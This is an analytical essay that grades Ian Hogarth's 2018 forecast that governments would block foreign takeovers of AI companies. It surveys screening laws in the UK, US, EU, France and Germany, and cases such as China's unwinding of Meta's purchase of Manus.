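# Ian Hogarth's 2018 forecast that states would block foreign takeovers of AI firms

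## What Hogarth forecast in 2018 and how to grade it

In *AI Nationalism*, an essay of 13 June 2018, the British investor Ian Hogarth forecast that governments would come to treat artificial intelligence as a national asset and protect the companies that build it, partly by blocking foreign takeovers. Hogarth had studied machine learning at Cambridge, co-founded the concert service Songkick and invested in more than 30 start-ups. He had been presenting versions of the argument in talks to researchers, investors and politicians for nine months. Most of the essay is about other subjects, such as Chinese industrial policy and the risk of an arms race. The takeover forecast takes up only a few sentences, some of which commit him to more than others.

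### Why AI would make states protectionist

Hogarth starts from the claim that machine learning will unsettle relations between states. The country that invests in it most effectively could become the richest, and the one that invests earliest could gain military supremacy. More general AI could also speed up science, letting the leading state be the first to build, say, a working fusion reactor. Hogarth suspects that this effect may be the most destabilising. He compares machine learning to oil and nuclear weapons, where governments became the main actors fairly quickly once they saw what was at stake.

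Hogarth's case for protecting companies depends on who owns them. In 2018 the seven companies he considered dominant in AI (Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba) were all based in the US or China, and they paid even less tax abroad than at home. A country that only buys their products could therefore lose jobs to automation without being able to tax the profits to support the people who lost them. Hogarth takes this point from Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who expected such countries to become economically dependent on the US or China, a prospect Hogarth calls "a new kind of colonialism". Hogarth also estimated that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of research, so a single takeover might put a good part of a country's capacity under foreign control. And protection seemed to have worked for China, the only country besides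 the US with AI companies of that size.

Hogarth concedes the objection that talent and capital cross borders all the time. DeepMind, the London laboratory at the centre of the essay, had taken its first money from Silicon Valley and Hong Kong. He replies that the economic and military consequences of AI will be large enough to force governments to put their own citizens first. This is closer to an assertion than an argument, and it leaves a gap that matters for grading the forecast. A government that wants a strong AI industry can subsidise one, and Hogarth doesn't show why it would block takeovers instead.

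### What the forecast commits Hogarth to

The essay does contain a menu of options. Hogarth lists nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most to the least common over the previous decade:

1. Fund research and universities.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic companies and concerns.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
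5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign companies from acquiring domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block partnerships between them and foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth then forecasts that in "the next few years" states will turn much more often to the options at the bottom. Blocking acquisitions is sixth, so counting it as part of "the bottom" is a slight stretch, but the next sentence addresses it directly, predicting that political leaders "will start to question" whether acquisitions of key AI start-ups should be "blocked or perhaps even reversed".

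This wording is much weaker than the essay's opening summary, where Hogarth writes that "increased protectionist state action" will support national champions and block takeovers by foreign firms. The summary's forecast comes true only if governments stop deals, whereas a few speeches would satisfy the weaker wording, which makes it hardly worth grading. The stronger wording is the fairer test of blocking because Hogarth presents it as part of his central prediction. Reversal appears only in the weaker version, qualified by "perhaps". Neither version gives a probability or a number of deals.

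The grading should also leave out Hogarth's own preferences. He explicitly warned in the essay that predicting something differs from thinking it good, and he called nationalism a dangerous path. He wanted AI to become a global public good, ideally with DeepMind as an independent non-profit, and in the meantime he favoured more protection for British AI companies. His call for protection was advice to the British government, and he doubted anyone would take it. Conservative MPs kept citing British Leyland, the carmaker whose state rescue went badly; Labour was more interested in railways; and Brexit was distracting everyone. He thought the government would "at present" do nothing if Amazon, Google or Tencent bid for one of the five promising British firms he named.

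Readers have mostly praised the essay for reasons other than its takeover forecast. Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, judged that the prediction of states competing for supremacy in AI did not look exaggerated. Davies (2024), in *A Lost Decade?*, called the essay prescient because talk of an AI arms race had become mainstream. Neither checked whether governments had blocked any takeovers. The investor Matt Clifford recommended the essay in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, the week it appeared. He disagreed only about Labour, which he thought might well take up radical technology policy, conceivably even nationalising DeepMind. Clifford was hardly a neutral reader, since Hogarth thanks him for feedback on the piece.

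### DeepMind, and a mistake about Arm

Hogarth's "canonical example" is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, four years after the company was founded. (The journalist Parmy Olson gives the price as $650 million, about the same at the exchange rate of the time.) DeepMind had already taught a program to play Atari games, but the sale came before AlphaGo, the system that beat a world champion at Go. British politicians paid little attention to the sale. Davies found no formal government statement on it and only one mention of DeepMind in that year's parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research funding months after the deal had closed.

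Hogarth does not fault DeepMind's founders for selling to Google. To stay independent, DeepMind would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 with no revenue, which in 2014 would have been "a tall order", and Google had been an excellent parent. But he finds it hard to believe that the sale did not leave the UK worse off. He asks whether the government should have blocked it, or should even now buy DeepMind back, but these questions are not predictions.

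Hogarth's later writing shifts responsibility for preventing sales from the state to founders and their backers. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?*, Hogarth (2024) says the cost of DeepMind's sale looks "even more stark" than in 2018, but blames a lack of investors bold enough to fund the company's independence. He argues that Europeans should stop selling their best companies to American buyers, and that government should clear away obstacles such as German notary fees.

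Hogarth mentions the chip designer Arm once, as an example of Britain's skill at building great technology companies. He says nothing of its sale to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2016, nearly two years before the essay, and mentions SoftBank only as the owner of a large investment fund. A common summary of the essay is therefore wrong to include Arm as a second lost champion.

Hogarth's later writing doesn't contain the complaint about Arm's 2016 sale either, though an interview or a talk might. The 2024 essay counts Arm as a success and credits that to the failure of Nvidia's later bid. The investment notes on Hogarth's blog, up to *Why I invested in Orbital*, discuss DeepMind several times but don't mention the 2016 sale. Hermann Hauser, one of Arm's founders, did call the sale a loss, as IBTimes UK reported in *ARM founder laments SoftBank takeover as 'loss to UK'*. Cambridge Judge Business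 School's *Arm wrestle* (2021) also has him calling it a sad day for British technology. By 2021 the idea had spread. In *UK worries about national security in $40bn Softbank-Nvidia deal*, Hughes (2021) described the question of whether Britain should have blocked the 2016 sale as a subtext of the debate over its new screening law. Someone looking back could easily attribute these views to Hogarth by mistake.

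### A version with a deadline

Sixteen days after the essay, Hogarth and Benaich published a much more precise prediction. *State of AI* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2018), the first of what became an annual survey of the field, closed with eight predictions for the next 12 months. The sixth was that the government of an OECD country (the OECD is a group of mostly rich democracies) would block a US or Chinese technology company from acquiring a leading machine learning company, defined as one worth more than $100 million.

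Hogarth's forecast failed. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which contains the survey's running scorecard, marks it "Miss" and adds "Did not happen". The survey's publishers grade their own forecasts, so a miss is more believable than a hit would be. The failure was also ordinary, since four of the eight predictions from 2018 missed. Another miss was the prediction that American and Chinese technology companies would spend over $5 billion on European machine learning companies in the same period, so governments had fewer large purchases to block than expected.

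The failed prediction shows that Hogarth expected the change sooner than it came, but it does not refute the essay's forecast about "the next few years". The prediction's $100 million threshold and its requirement that the target be a machine learning company also exclude many deals that the essay's broader language would cover. Benaich and Hogarth included American buyers alongside Chinese ones, which shows that they thought it plausible that an OECD government would stop a US company, even though a Chinese case alone would have fulfilled the prediction.

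### What had already happened by June 2018

Hogarth's forecast earns less credit than one that predicted a change of direction, because it extended a trend he had already documented. His essay's timeline of the AI race records that Germany failed in 2016 to prevent a €4.5 billion Chinese takeover of Kuka, which makes industrial robots. It then reports growing use of CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals and can refer them to the president to be blocked. One target was the Chinese bid for Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. Hogarth lists that case under 2017, but the State of AI Report (2020) dates it to December 2016 and says that both Germany and the US blocked the deal. The same list includes a Chinese-backed fund's $1.3 billion bid for the chipmaker Lattice, which the US blocked in September 2017.

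Two events from 2018 most closely match the forecast. In January France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval. In March President Trump blocked Broadcom's $117 billion bid for Qualcomm, an American chip company. Hogarth cites the Qualcomm case as a sign of tension between the US and China over semiconductors, but Broadcom was based in Singapore, as Cambridge Judge Business School notes.

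The US was already stopping Chinese purchases of chip companies before Hogarth published in June 2018, so more such blocks would prove little about his forecast. The spread of the practice to other countries and to companies whose main business is AI would have been new. Hogarth's timeline contains no block on an American buyer and no completed deal that a government reversed.

### How a government stops a deal

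Hogarth's forecast concerns investment screening, in which a government reviews a purchase or investment for risks to national security. The concern is usually foreign buyers, though some laws also cover domestic ones, including the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), in force since January 2022. Merger control is a separate review for harm to competition, whatever the buyer's nationality. If a competition authority stops a merger because it would leave customers with too little choice, that is not evidence of nationalism, even if the buyer is foreign. Authorities may review the same deal for both security and competition, as they did with Nvidia's bid for Arm, and it can be hard to tell which concern decided the outcome.

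A call-in is a government's decision to examine a particular deal in depth. The government may then clear the deal, give conditional clearance (permission on set terms, such as keeping certain work in the country), or impose a block, a binding order that the deal may not go ahead. If the buyer has already completed the purchase, the government can reverse it with an unwinding order. In Britain, any decision under the NSI Act that blocks a deal, unwinds it or sets conditions on it is called a final order, so the number of final orders can exceed the number of blocks.

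Many deals are abandoned, meaning that the parties drop them before any authority issues a final decision. Their reasons may include a hostile review, a fall in the share price or both. Hughes also pointed out that Britain could officially approve Nvidia's purchase of Arm on terms so tough that they amounted to a veto. Formal blocks therefore understate how often governments obstruct deals. They are still the best thing to count, because counting every collapsed deal as a block would treat deals that failed for commercial reasons as evidence for the forecast.

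### The four claims

Taken apart, the forecast yields four claims that the record up to December 2026 can confirm or contradict.

| Claim | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review: screening powers spread to AI | Several governments besides France and the US bring AI companies under investment screening by law | Governments leave AI out, or announce rules and never enact them |
| Blocking: states use the powers on AI and chip firms | More than one country blocks foreign purchases of such firms, and more often than before June 2018 | The powers go unused, or the blocks fall on other industries |
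| Friendly buyers: states stop companies from allied countries too | Governments block allied buyers of AI or chip firms on security grounds, and more than once | Allied buyers keep getting through, with or without conditions |
| Reversal: some completed deals come undone | At least one government makes a buyer give up an AI or chip firm that it already owns | Every completed deal stands |

The claim that states would review foreign takeovers is the easiest to satisfy, and Hogarth deserves the least credit for it, given the French announcement five months earlier. When the essay discusses blocking takeovers, it refers to AI companies, but the cases in its timeline involve makers of chips, chip equipment and robots. It seems reasonable to count blocks that protect chip firms, and to give more weight to those that protect companies whose main product is AI.

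The claim that governments will block friendly buyers, meaning companies from allied countries, is partly a reconstruction. Hogarth implies it but never states it outright. His main example is an American company buying a British one, two of the three bidders he imagines for other British firms are American, and his summary refers to "foreign firms" without exempting allies. This is also the claim that separates AI nationalism from ordinary rivalry with China. If governments block only Chinese buyers, Hogarth mostly predicted a continuation of what happened in 2016 and 2017.

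One reversed takeover is enough to meet the reversal part of the forecast, because Hogarth's wording, "perhaps even reversed", is so tentative. A reversal counts whether the state buys the company from its owner, as Hogarth suggested for DeepMind and Google, or orders the owner to sell.

Timing affects how all four are graded. "The next few years" from June 2018 might run to 2021 or, generously, to 2023, while the record now covers eight and a half years. A block or an unwinding order from 2025 or 2026 is evidence that Hogarth was right about the direction of policy but wrong about its speed.

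## Did governments gain the power to review AI takeovers?

British ministers probably could not have blocked Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Their powers came from the Enterprise Act 2002, mainly a merger control law, which let them intervene on a few public interest grounds such as national security. Outside defence contracting and the media, they could do so only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or if the merger created or enlarged a share of at least 25% of some British market. DeepMind had no revenue. Ministers used the national security ground only about a dozen times in almost two decades.

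Ministers widened these powers in two steps. On 11 June 2018, two days before Hogarth published, they cut the turnover threshold for review to £1 million for companies working on military and dual-use goods, computing hardware (chiefly processor design) and quantum technology. They could also now review a takeover of such a company if it had 25% of a market, even if the buyer added nothing to that share. On 21 July 2020, two years after the essay, they extended both changes to AI, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials. Buyers still had no duty to report a deal. Ministers used this law when they intervened in Nvidia's bid for Arm.

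The NSI Act took over the national security part of this system on 4 January 2022. The UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024) traces the Act to a consultation paper of October 2017 and proposals of July 2018. Those proposals still relied on voluntary notification and assumed about 200 filings a year. The bill that reached Parliament in November 2020 made notification compulsory in 17 areas of the economy, including AI, computing hardware and advanced materials.

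### A British AI company under the NSI Act

Suppose an American company agrees to buy 60% of a London start-up whose software identifies vehicles in drone footage. The buyer first has to work out whether the start-up legally counts as an AI company. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that define the 17 areas, describes AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way designed to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective.

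That is broad, but a second test is narrower. The regulations cover AI research and products only if they serve one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The target must also carry on the activity in the UK. The drone start-up clearly qualifies. A company that builds a general chatbot might not, and some respondents to an official call for evidence in 2023 wanted the government to add generative AI for that reason. It is even arguable whether the regulations would have covered DeepMind as it was in 2014, when it was known for a program that played Atari games.

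The duty to notify also depends on the size of the stake. It applies when a buyer's shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. There is no minimum turnover, and a British company buying the same 60% would also have to notify. Buyers do not have to give notice of smaller stakes or purchases of assets such as patents, but ministers can still call these in if they give the buyer enough influence or control.

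The American company cannot complete the purchase until the government clears it. Officials first check that the filing is complete, which took an average of 11 working days for compulsory filings in 2025–26. Ministers then have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, and they tend to use nearly all of that time. They may call it in only if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

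A call-in starts a second review period of 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45 more, and then further if the buyer agrees. The period pauses while the parties answer formal requests for information. At the end, ministers either clear the deal outright or issue a final order. According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the median deal that ended in a final order took 122 working days from filing, or nearly six months. Most final orders clear the deal with conditions. White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) lists typical conditions, such as restrictions on who may enter a site or see its data, and a duty to tell the government before taking certain actions.

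If the American company bought the start-up without notifying the government, the purchase would be legally void, though the buyer could apply for approval afterwards. The company could also be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and the individuals responsible could go to prison. Buyers probably fear the void purchase more than the fine because, according to White & Case, the government has never fined anyone for failing to notify. In 2025–26, the government identified 42 potential offences and accepted assurances that they would not happen again.

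The legal definition of AI determines who has to file, but ministers can also review deals that fall outside it. They can call in a qualifying deal in any part of the economy, for up to five years after completion if nobody notified them. This means they could review the sale of a chatbot company that had no duty to file.

### How much of the screening concerns AI

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to official figures in Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). It finished its initial review of 1,220 and called in 54 of them (4.4%). It also called in six deals that nobody had notified. It issued nine final orders, only one of which blocked a deal.

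| Year to March | Notifications | Call-ins | AI share of call-ins | Final orders | Blocked or unwound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 15% | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 21% | 17 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 60 | 7% | 9 | 1 |

The first full year, 2022–23, was the harshest, with 15 final orders, five of which blocked or unwound a deal. Filings have risen by 46% since 2023–24 without a matching rise in blocked deals. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) also counts four abandoned deals in 2025–26.

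The AI percentages come to roughly six, twelve and four call-ins, so the fall in the latest year could easily be chance. AI also slipped from fourth to sixth place among the areas that buyers cite in notifications, as A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* points out, despite rapid growth and dealmaking in the industry. Defence dominates, with 58% of notifications. (One deal can count under several areas.)

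The government's 2024 report is a better guide to how officials regard AI. It gives the number of deals reviewed in each area from the start of the regime to March 2024. Of 1,471 compulsory and retrospective filings, 214 involved AI. Ministers called in 11 of those, or 5.1%, barely above the average of 4.9%. The rate was about twice as high for computing hardware (8 of 74) and advanced materials (18 of 180), the two areas that include semiconductors. At least in those years, then, AI deals worried officials about as often as the average deal, and less often than deals involving chips or special materials. Even this comparison is uncertain, because a deal filed under both AI and defence may have raised concerns only about defence.

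Most AI deals that ministers call in also seem to go through. In 2024–25, AI featured in 29% of the 35 cases that closed without a final order, or about ten, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). The parties abandoned a few of those 35 deals. The report names synthetic biology and transport as the only areas with no final orders that year, so AI must have featured in at least one of the 17 issued. In 2025–26, none of the nine final orders involved AI.

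The government does not report semiconductors separately, so the same shares cannot be calculated for them. Five of the nine final orders in 2025–26 were in advanced materials, but two of those five concerned graphene. None were in computing hardware.

### The planned change to the AI definition

The UK government now intends to narrow the AI category. It consulted from July to October 2025 and published its decisions on 12 March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The compulsory regime would apply to companies that create or modify AI systems but not, in most cases, to those that only use them. Buyers would no longer have to file to acquire a business that only licenses another company's AI, or that adjusts and tests a system as part of routine deployment.

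This would remove paperwork for companies Hogarth was never worried about, so it is hardly a retreat from AI nationalism. The consultation draft would even have covered more developers, by adding work that creates or improves AI capabilities. The government also plans a separate semiconductor category and refused requests to exclude mature chip technology from it. According to the consultation, all the changes together would result in between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

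None of these changes had become law by the autumn of 2026. The existing rules stay in force until new regulations take effect, and ministers had promised only to put those regulations before Parliament later in the year. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, and the new government announced that the screening unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department. On 28 September, Dan Spacie wrote in RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* that the changes still awaited secondary legislation.

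### The United States, France, Germany and the EU

In the US, CFIUS could already review any deal that gave a foreigner control of an American company, including an AI company. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, also let it review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the investor a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. FIRRMA also made some filings compulsory for the first time. It does not name AI as a sector. Whether a technology is "critical" depends largely on export controls, which cover many advanced chips but only parts of AI, such as certain software for analysing satellite images. The US restricts exports to some countries more than others, so whether a buyer must file can depend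 on its country.

France followed through on its January 2018 announcement with a decree that November, which took effect in January 2019. It requires foreign buyers to get approval before taking control of companies that do research and development in AI or semiconductors, if the work is meant for use in another sensitive field such as defence or energy.

Germany tightened its rules on foreign takeovers in 2017, after the sale of Kuka, but did not add AI and chips until May 2021. Buyers from outside the EU must now notify the government when they acquire 20% of the votes in an AI or chip company covered by the rules. The German definition of AI, like the British one, depends on what the technology can be used for. It covers products suited to cyber attacks, surveillance, or impersonating people to spread disinformation.

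The EU regulation of March 2019 lists AI and semiconductors among the technologies governments may consider when judging a foreign investment. But it only set up a way for governments and the European Commission to share information and comments. It did not require countries to screen investments or buyers to give notice, and it left the final decision to national governments. The recent revision, however, requires every member state to screen investments on a common minimum list that includes AI and semiconductors. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026) gives January 2028 as the date the revision takes effect.

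| Measure | First proposed | AI or chips named? | Must buyers notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law, 2018 | November 2017 | Neither as a sector | In some cases |
| French decree, 2018 | January 2018 | Both | Yes |
| EU regulation, 2019 | September 2017 | Both | No |
| German rules, 2021 | After the essay | Both | Yes, for non-EU buyers |
| UK NSI Act, in force 2022 | October 2017, in outline | AI by name, chips within two other areas | Yes, in 17 areas |
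| EU revision, due 2028 | January 2024 | Both | Yes, for the common list |

### How much credit the forecast earns

Most of these measures had already been proposed when Hogarth wrote. Senator John Cornyn introduced the FIRRMA bill on 8 November 2017, and committees in both houses of Congress had approved it by the end of May 2018. The European Commission's draft of September 2017 named AI, robotics and semiconductors. Anyone following investment law in June 2018 could have predicted, without any theory of AI, that several Western governments would soon have stronger powers over technology takeovers.

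Hogarth was more accurate about what states would do than about why. He expected them to act because AI would determine which of them became rich and powerful. The American bill's sponsors were worried about Chinese investors taking small stakes in start-ups to gain access to their technology, of which AI was one of several kinds. Germany was reacting to Chinese purchases of industrial companies. Spain brought AI and semiconductors under compulsory approval in March 2020 because the pandemic had made its companies cheap. Each of these laws covers AI as part of a long list, and judging by the British figures, officials appear to spend far more time on defence.

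Hogarth deserves some credit for foreseeing how far the trend would go. Britain and Germany now require buyers of AI companies to notify the government, which nobody had announced in June 2018. Britain is the more striking case, because Hogarth doubted that its politicians would do much. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain now receives almost four times as many notifications as Germany. This is partly because Britain defines defence work broadly.

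Claim 1 came true. By January 2022, Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain had all joined France and the US in screening purchases of AI companies, well within a fair reading of "the next few years". Hogarth deserves only modest credit, because the prediction was fairly safe.

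## Which takeovers did governments block or reverse?

Since June 2018, at least five governments have blocked or reversed foreign purchases of AI or chip firms. Nearly all of the targets were in the chip business. The exception is Manus, a start-up that sells an AI agent (software that carries out long tasks on its own). China ordered Meta to give up the company in April 2026, four months after Meta bought it.

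The table lists the best-known cases. It counts suppliers of chipmaking equipment and chip-design software as chip firms, and it is not complete.

| Target and product | Type | Buyer | Power used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, AI agent | AI | Meta, US | Chinese security review | Unwinding order, April 2026; sold back by August |
| LPE, Italy, chipmaking equipment | Chips | Shenzhen Invenland, China | Italian "golden power" law | Blocked, 2021 |
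| Magnachip, South Korea, display chips | Chips | Wise Road Capital, China | CFIUS review | Abandoned, December 2021 |
| University of Manchester, licence for vision sensors | Chips | Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, China | NSI Act | Blocked, July 2022 |
| Pulsic, UK, chip-design software | Chips | Super Orange, Hong Kong | NSI Act | Blocked, August 2022 |
| Elmos, Germany, one chip factory | Chips | Silex, Sweden, Chinese-owned | German foreign trade law | Blocked, November 2022 |
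| Newport Wafer Fab, UK, chip factory | Chips | Nexperia, Netherlands, Chinese-owned | NSI Act | Unwinding order, November 2022; sold 2024 |
| Rain AI, US, chips for AI | Chips | Prosperity7, Saudi Arabia (a stake only) | CFIUS review | Stake reportedly sold under pressure, 2023 |
| FTDI, UK, USB chips | Chips | FTDI Holding, Chinese-owned | NSI Act | Unwinding order, November 2024 |
| Emcore, US, one chip unit | Chips | HieFo, US, controlled by a Chinese citizen | Presidential order | Unwinding order, January 2026 |
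| Musical.ly, video app, now part of TikTok | Uses AI | ByteDance, China | Presidential order, then a 2024 law | Unwinding order, 2020; US business restructured 2026 |
| ABB's robotics business in China | Uses AI | SoftBank, Japan | Chinese security review | Blocked, November 2026 |
| Jupiter Systems, US, video walls | Neither | Suirui, China | Presidential order | Unwinding order, July 2025 |

### The American, British and German cases

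American presidents rarely issue formal orders against takeovers, and the two most recent in the table concerned small businesses, neither of them an AI company. In July 2025, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, whose screens are used in control rooms. Suirui had bought the company in 2020. In January 2026, he ordered HieFo to give up the chip business it had bought from Emcore for about $2.9 million.

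A legal analysis of the Manus case published by Chambers also covers the much larger TikTok case. CFIUS retroactively reviewed ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, and an August 2020 order required ByteDance to divest TikTok's American business. ByteDance still owned it in 2024, when Congress passed a law that would bar TikTok from the American market unless ByteDance sold. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A joint venture took over the business in early 2026, with American investors holding a majority and ByteDance keeping just under 20%. AI was part of the dispute because the American government's concerns included manipulation of the app's recommendation algorithm, but that technology came from ByteDance, not from Musical.ly.

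CFIUS often stops deals without issuing an order. In 2021, it told the parties to Magnachip's sale that the deal posed a risk to national security, although the company's factories and nearly all its staff were in South Korea. They dropped the deal that December. The closest US example involving an AI company is Rain AI. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had forced Prosperity7, the venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in the start-up. However, Prosperity7 held only a minority stake, and the government never published a decision.

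In July 2022, British ministers used the NSI Act to block a deal for the first time, stopping the University of Manchester from licensing a vision sensor that processes images inside the camera chip. This is the British case closest to AI, but it involved a licence rather than a takeover. A month later, ministers stopped the sale of Pulsic, whose software helps engineers lay out circuits.

Nexperia took full control of the Newport factory in Wales in July 2021, before the NSI Act came into force, but the Act let ministers call in deals completed since November 2020. They ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the factory, and the American company Vishay bought it in 2024. In Germany, the cabinet stopped Elmos from selling a factory that made older types of car chip to Silex for €85 million. Elmos later sold it to Littelfuse, another American company. Both governments objected to Chinese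 ownership but accepted American ownership, which is a narrower policy than the one Hogarth described.

### How China made Meta give up Manus

Manus began in Beijing. According to Chambers, the founder, Xiao Hong, and his colleagues set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022, and its engineers reportedly built the early version of the product. A Singapore company with a similar name followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and attracted users quickly. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent opened a file of job applications, then scored and ranked the candidates.

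That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, at a reported valuation of about $500 million. Senator John Cornyn, who had introduced the FIRRMA bill, attacked Benchmark for investing (Fortune, 2025). By mid-2025 Manus had moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. American policy probably encouraged the move. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains that US limits on investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025, led investors to demand that start-ups with Chinese origins relocate their staff and close their Chinese operations.

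Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. It did not disclose the price, which Fortune put at more than $2 billion and other press reports put at roughly $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These promises may have reassured the US government, but they gave the Chinese government more reason to object.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology imports and exports, outbound investment, and cross-border data transfers and acquisitions. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China. The ministry said it knew nothing about this.

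On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, announced that its security review office had prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to revoke the deal, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-line statement gave no reasons and did not mention Meta, as the Associated Press noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

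The legal basis was China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since 18 January 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the process. A foreign investor must file before taking control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They may then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and Chinese law allows no appeal. If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, it must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

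Lawyers disagree about how much export controls mattered. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks the transfer of AI technology raised serious concerns under those rules. Morgan Lewis argues that officials chose the security review because the list of controlled technologies did not specifically cover AI agents or large language models, and because export controls do not let officials unwind a completed deal. Morgan Lewis's explanation looks stronger, because on 16 October 2026 China proposed changes to the list covering 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, which suggests that officials saw gaps in it.

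Meta already owned Manus, although some lawyers described the purchase as "proposed". A person familiar with the matter told The Information that Benchmark had already paid out its proceeds to its own investors. The mergers lawyer Frank Aquila thought Meta would struggle to recover the money. Meta maintained that the deal had been lawful but did not contest the order. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June.

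A group of former investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, eventually bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced the separation on 11 August and warned that the company would delete some users' data from the months under Meta, though users could back it up and restore it. Manus said on 1 September that it had formally resumed independent operations.

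China's order left Manus more Chinese-owned than it had been before Meta bought it. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the purchase, did not join the buyback. Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder, a person close to Manus told Caixin.

### Was Manus still a Chinese company?

By most formal tests, the company that ran Manus was not Chinese. It was registered in Singapore, its largest shareholder was American, and by December 2025 it reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment within China, so an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one seems to fall outside that definition.

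The case for Chinese jurisdiction rests on where the technology and the team came from. Chambers infers this reasoning from the order's reference to a "Manus project". Officials appear to have treated the Beijing start-up and the Singapore company as one continuous business, with the same product and mostly the same people. Chinese law covers investment made "directly or indirectly", so they could treat Meta's purchase as an indirect acquisition of something built in China. Chambers acknowledges that the published decision doesn't identify the project's assets or activities. The decision is final, so no court will test the theory.

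China could enforce this theory because the parties still had something to lose there. Morgan Lewis lists the leverage officials have: the buyer's suppliers and revenue in China, the founders' families, and any remaining staff or customers. It would be much harder to enforce the theory against a company whose founders and buyer had no such ties.

Manus is best described as a Chinese-built company that had moved abroad. It fits Hogarth's phrase "domestic AI companies" only loosely, but it supports his broader argument well. He expected governments to regard AI companies as national assets, and China regarded Manus as one even after it had left. Its nationality doesn't affect the grade for reversal, because Meta owned an AI company and a government made Meta give it up.

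### SoftBank's bid for ABB's robots

China's second intervention of 2026 concerned an agreement by SoftBank, a Japanese company, to buy the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss engineering company. SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to pay $5.375 billion, subject to approval in the EU, China and the US, according to its *Acquisition of ABB Ltd's Robotics Business* (2025). The division had about 7,000 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion in 2024.

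On 4 November 2026, SoftBank received notice that China's security review office had prohibited it from buying ABB's robotics business in China. The Financial Times reported that officials would not approve the $5.4 billion sale at all, but both companies said the formal order covers only the Chinese business. According to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026), the companies were still in talks on 7 November and had not explained what would happen to the global sale. The sale had stalled by then, but neither company had abandoned it.

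China's reported reason for blocking SoftBank's deal with ABB has more to do with AI than the takeover target does. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Beijing Reportedly Feared Chinese Robot Data Could End Up Training OpenAI's Models*, reports at third hand, from the Financial Times, that officials feared data from robots in China would leave the country and help train AI models. SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026) also mentions concern about data leaving China, but the government has not published its reasons.

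Jurisdiction is clearer in this case than in Manus, because the order applies to a business inside China. But a local order can still stop a global deal if the contract requires that country's approval before closing. This happened in 2001, when the European Commission blocked General Electric's merger with Honeywell, although both companies were American.

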